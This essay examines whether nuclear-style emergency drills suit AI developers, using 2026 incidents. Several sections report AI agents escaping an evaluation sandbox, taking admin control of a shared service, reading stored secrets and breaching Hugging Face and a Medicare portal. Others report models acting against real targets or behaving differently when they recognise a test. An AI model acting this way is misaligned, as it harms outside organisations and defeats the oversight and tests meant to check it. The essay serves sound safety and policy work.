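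Governments have held tabletop exercises too. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, ran the first federal tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from government agencies and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, spent four hours in Reston, Virginia, working through an attack on a system that used AI. The exercise focused on how companies and government would share information and coordinate their response. CISA used lessons from this exercise and a second one that September in a voluntary guide to such cooperation, published in January 2025.

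*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the first of two turns, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The officials could put pressure on its developer, but that meant acting against a company their own government had promoted. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, which removed that leverage.

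Because the participants had no thresholds agreed in advance, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues include pre-agreed thresholds and independent technical expertise among the priorities that emerged. A discussion around a table revealed both problems, which suggests that cheap exercises can expose serious faults in a plan.

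Other RAND exercises have tested the US government's response. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior members of the National Security Council and recommended a response. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, used five tabletop exercises to study how business and civil society could help manage the risks. Like the European sessions, these exercises were designed to inform policy, and we can learn little from them about whether a developer's own staff could contain one of its models in time.

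### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must review the framework at least once a year and report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical text but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. In the European Union, developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's reporting deadlines depend on the severity of the incident, and developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

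As Zhang and colleagues describe them, none of the three requires exercises. Companies may still practise so that they can meet the reporting deadlines. Someone has to notice the incident, decide that it meets the legal definition and get approval to report it. Officials in RAND's European exercises struggled with the second step.

SB 53 could also make a voluntary promise of drills enforceable. It requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote yearly drills into its framework and then skipped one might face a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI's 2023 promise carried no such risk. The possible penalty may give a company's lawyers a reason to leave drills out of the framework, even if its engineers hold them.

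China's national standards committee for cybersecurity issued non-binding emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. The guidelines cover preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. They also define four levels of severity, which offer companies a common scale for judging incidents. Officials in the European exercises lacked such a scale.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to be able to shut down their advanced AI systems, but it would not require them to rehearse doing so. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it after the Hugging Face incident. A company whose switch worked in a technical test could comply even if nobody on the night shift knew whether they were allowed to use it.

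Curi reports that a compulsory kill switch has support from both parties and from some in the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. She writes that company executives see no chance of regulation passing now and are instead trying to shape the laws that Congress would turn to after a first catastrophe.

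## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Reactor crews rehearse accidents, and this probably makes them better at handling real ones. If AI developers resemble reactor operators in the ways that matter, drills should help them too. That argument rests on six premises:

1. Serious incidents are foreseeable enough to rehearse.
2. A simulator can reproduce the system faithfully.
3. An identifiable crew has the authority to act.
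4. Known actions lead to a safe state, in which the system can be left without further harm.
5. People have time to act.
6. An outside body can require the practice and grade it.

Two incidents in 2026 tested most of these premises in practice. In both, OpenAI's models got into other organisations' computers during internal training or testing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

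OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared software service and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the shared service failed under the agents' traffic, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

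Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Another alert came on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluations five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face.

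The decision on 27 June resembles the one at Three Mile Island. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so suspicious activity could look like a sign that the test was working, just as a high water level usually meant too much water. *Managing the Unexpected*, by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes a similar mistake at NASA, where staff classed damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a familiar maintenance problem with its tiles.

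Practice with an ambiguous alert might have made the on-call staff more willing to pause the run. But somebody would have had to write that scenario, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. As after Davis-Besse, the warning had not reached the people who needed it.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, between about four and five in the morning Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching old training and evaluation runs.

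On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

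OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. It says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Drills alone would not have fixed the delay, because staff would have practiced the same policy of waiting. Nuclear plants' drills, by contrast, test staff against the 15-minute limit.

| Delay | Length | Could practice have shortened it? |
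|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: June alert to taking the shared service offline | 8 days | Probably, if the drill used an ambiguous alert |
| Hugging Face: 19 July alert to the first shutdowns | 5½ hours | Yes |
| Hugging Face: start of the breach to notification | 9 days | Only by speeding up the earlier steps, since OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link |
| Medicare: breach to discovery | Up to 54 days | No, this needed monitoring |
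| Medicare: discovery to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | Yes, if OpenAI had set a deadline |
| Medicare: email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Yes, if the government had taken part |

A joint exercise could have exposed the last problem in an afternoon. OpenAI staff would have had to find out whom to call in Canberra, and Services Australia staff would have learned that an urgent warning could sit in an inbox for a day and a half.

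### Foreseeing the incident

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, challenges the first premise in a 2023 preprint on safety culture. He argues that most safety cultures grow out of routines, such as checklists and exercises, that address current risks, which people take seriously because they encounter them at work. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people other than those responsible, so routines cannot reinforce good habits in the same way. He is more hopeful about risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

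Manheim's objection has lost some force since 2023. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent leaving its test environment is a current risk, and developers have records they can use to build a scenario. Manheim is still right about incidents with no precedent. A drill based on the events of July would be poor preparation for a model that spent months quietly altering its developer's research.

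Research on high-reliability organisations, such as the air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers that Perrow's critics point to, offers a partial reply. These organisations study small failures, resist simple explanations and let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Weick and Sutcliffe also warn that a plan can do harm, because people interpret events to fit it. On this view, the best drills teach staff the habit of doubting their first explanation, which is useful even if the next incident is new.

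How well these habits transfer is uncertain. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes on this literature, cites a hospital programme that reported cutting serious safety events to zero over nine years, but calls the result hard to believe, partly because the definition of such an event depends on a vague "standard of care". The notes also say that hospitals and aircraft carriers do roughly the same work every day and learn of their mistakes quickly, while AI researchers often do neither. This limits how much drills can help with decisions about how to train a model. Answering alerts is closer to hospital work, because staff do it every day and can soon find out whether they were right.

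### Simulating the system

AI developers have one advantage over nuclear plants because their systems are already software. They can copy their monitoring screens exactly and replay the records of a real incident. But an AI model is harder to simulate than a reactor, whose physics is known, because nobody has equations that predict what an AI agent will do next.

Small differences in the set-up can also change the result greatly. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI gives its customers. A simulator that got those details wrong might therefore fail to show attacks that the agent would carry out in real use.

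Staff can still practise without an accurate prediction of what the model will do, since they need only a believable series of signals. But a recording does not respond to their actions. If they block one route, real agents may look for another, as they did after OpenAI rebuilt the shared service. A drill that could not show this would have the same fault as the simulator in Lynchburg and might leave staff too confident. A simple remedy would be to have a person play the agents and react to each move, though the drill would then include only the reactions that person could think of.

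### The crew and its authority

A reactor has a named crew on shift, and everyone knows who is in charge. In an emergency, federal rules let a licensed senior operator approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions when this is immediately needed to protect the public.

OpenAI's arrangements were less clear. The company reports that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so the response may need several specialist teams. It is now specifying which teams must take part and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Until a developer has made those decisions, participants in a drill will spend most of their time asking each other for permission.

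Nuclear emergencies can spread beyond the control room, as happened at Fukushima. Plants handle this by giving a few people authority and rehearsing how they call on the rest. AI developers could do the same, which would answer the objection that no fixed crew could cover so many kinds of incident. The comparison assumes that such a crew exists, and this is false only at companies that have not appointed one.

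### Reaching a safe state

Reactor operators know they must stop the chain reaction, keep the core covered with water and remove the heat. A developer can stop a model that runs only on its own computers, but that may not end the incident. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Earlier, on 19 July, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using material that previous agents had left behind. Such material is a little like the heat in a shut-down core, because it can do damage after the original process has stopped.

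If a model has been copied, the developer also has to find the copies. If the developer has released the weights openly, it cannot recall them. It can only warn the companies that host the model, publish what it knows and help likely victims defend themselves. Staff can practise those steps, which limit the damage but do not restore control. For openly released models, the important rehearsal comes before the release, while the developer can still decide against it.

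Shutting down a model can be dangerous when other services depend on it. If hospitals use the model to schedule operations, turning it off could hurt patients, much as cutting a nuclear plant's power supply can disable its cooling. The developer needs a fallback, such as an older model, and has to know that customers can switch to it in time. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an off switch, but using it safely depends on preparations like these.

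The fourth premise holds fairly well for an internal test and poorly for a model that many people rely on or have downloaded. Interrupting an evaluation usually does little harm, so the decision to let the June run continue is harder to defend.

### Time to act

At Three Mile Island the crew had more than two hours to find the leak. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder. That was long enough for people to have intervened if they had known about it. The Medicare breach, by contrast, was over in about an hour.

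Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the year's incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests. If he is right, companies should spend on monitoring before they spend on drills. The Medicare case supports him, since practice doesn't help people who receive no alert. But in June OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm, and the people who investigated it let the run continue.

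The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in one of its evaluations in July. It opened an investigation within an hour of noticing the activity, according to Cyber Daily. By then the agents had been active for some time. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), dates the activity from 25 to 28 July.

Some attacks will be too fast for anyone to stop by hand. Nuclear plants rely on automatic equipment for the fastest accidents, and OpenAI is working on a similar system that ends an evaluation if the staff it pages do not answer quickly. Drills would then focus on what staff do after the automatic response, including deciding whether it is safe to start again.

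### Outside examiners

The NRC keeps resident inspectors, who are federal employees, at nuclear plants. Owners must give them the same unfettered access as regular plant staff and make sure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks. The NRC can fine the owner or shut down the plant.

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access like that of employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the evaluators' reports but cannot veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations. These four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope,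 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators may be able to see nearly as much as resident inspectors can, at least at Anthropic. They have much less power, because they are there by agreement and the main penalty they can impose is publicity. Neither they nor anyone else licenses an AI developer's staff the way the NRC licenses reactor operators.

Outsiders investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, but because of the investigation's scope, OpenAI remains the main source on how its own staff responded. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to understand the models' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), lists dates in scope that end on 13 July, six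 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations.

The law does not yet fill this gap. European reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI used only internally, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But a private body can pressure companies by inspecting and rating them, as INPO does. Evaluators who already work in a developer's offices could choose the date of a drill, watch it and publish the result. This would require only the company's consent, but a company that expected to do badly could refuse.

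### When the model recognises a test

A reactor behaves the same way whether or not there is a drill. A simulator crew knows that the accident is invented, but this does not affect the simulated pumps. AI models, however, sometimes generate statements that they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do.

This is a serious problem for tests of what a model would do in real use. If the model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. AISI ran into this problem when it followed up its July incident, in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of that action. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target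 was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said that such an attack would be harmful when researchers asked it separately.

The model may have taken the action even though it could judge it correctly, or it may not have believed what the researchers had told it about the target. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate does not show whether they are better behaved or better at spotting a test.

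Mistaking a real event for an exercise is also dangerous. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. People are prone to the same mistake. OpenAI's responders knew the activity in June came from an evaluation, which may have made it seem less urgent.

Drills that train staff test whether people notice a problem, make a decision and tell the right person. How the model interprets the situation therefore matters little, as long as the model is not taking part. Organisers can keep it out by using recorded signals or having a person play the agents. A live model may recognise the exercise and behave unusually well, which would make the drill too easy for the staff.

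AI systems now do some of the responders' work, which further complicates the comparison. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts in its search for similar incidents. An AI monitor might recognise a drill and treat a fake alert differently from a real one. Companies therefore need to test their monitors separately and should not take a good result in a staff drill as proof that the monitor would have raised the alarm.

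### An illustrative exercise

The exercise below is invented but based on the Hugging Face incident. The team is an on-call engineer, a security responder, the researcher in charge of the evaluation and a manager with authority to stop it. They work on copies of their usual screens, and a person plays the agents. The first signal misleadingly looks like an ordinary overload.

| Minute | What the team learns | What it must do to pass |
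|---|---|---|
| 0 | A shared service fails at 3 a.m. on a Saturday. Graphs show heavy traffic from a hacking evaluation. | Save the logs before restarting the service. |
| 10 | The researcher says that heavy traffic is normal for this test. | Nothing graded |
| 20 | The logs show an administrator account that nobody on the team recognises. | Pause the evaluation by minute 50, unless the team can show that the account is harmless. |
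| 60 | Another company reports suspicious traffic from the developer's network. | Speak to a named person there by minute 120 and share what is known so far. |
| 150 | A senior researcher asks to restart the evaluation because a launch is close. | Refuse until the manager has a written explanation of how the agents gained control and evidence that nothing they left behind still works. |

The four graded tasks are modelled on the NRC's critical tasks. A team that misses any one of them fails, retrains, and takes a different scenario. The 30 minutes allowed for pausing the evaluation match OpenAI's current rule. The hour allowed for reaching the other company is a guess that should be corrected after the first few drills.

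An outside examiner would choose the date and the scenario's outcome. In some runs, the overload should be genuine and the unknown account should belong to a new contractor. Otherwise, staff will learn to stop the evaluation as soon as they suspect a drill, without working out what is wrong.
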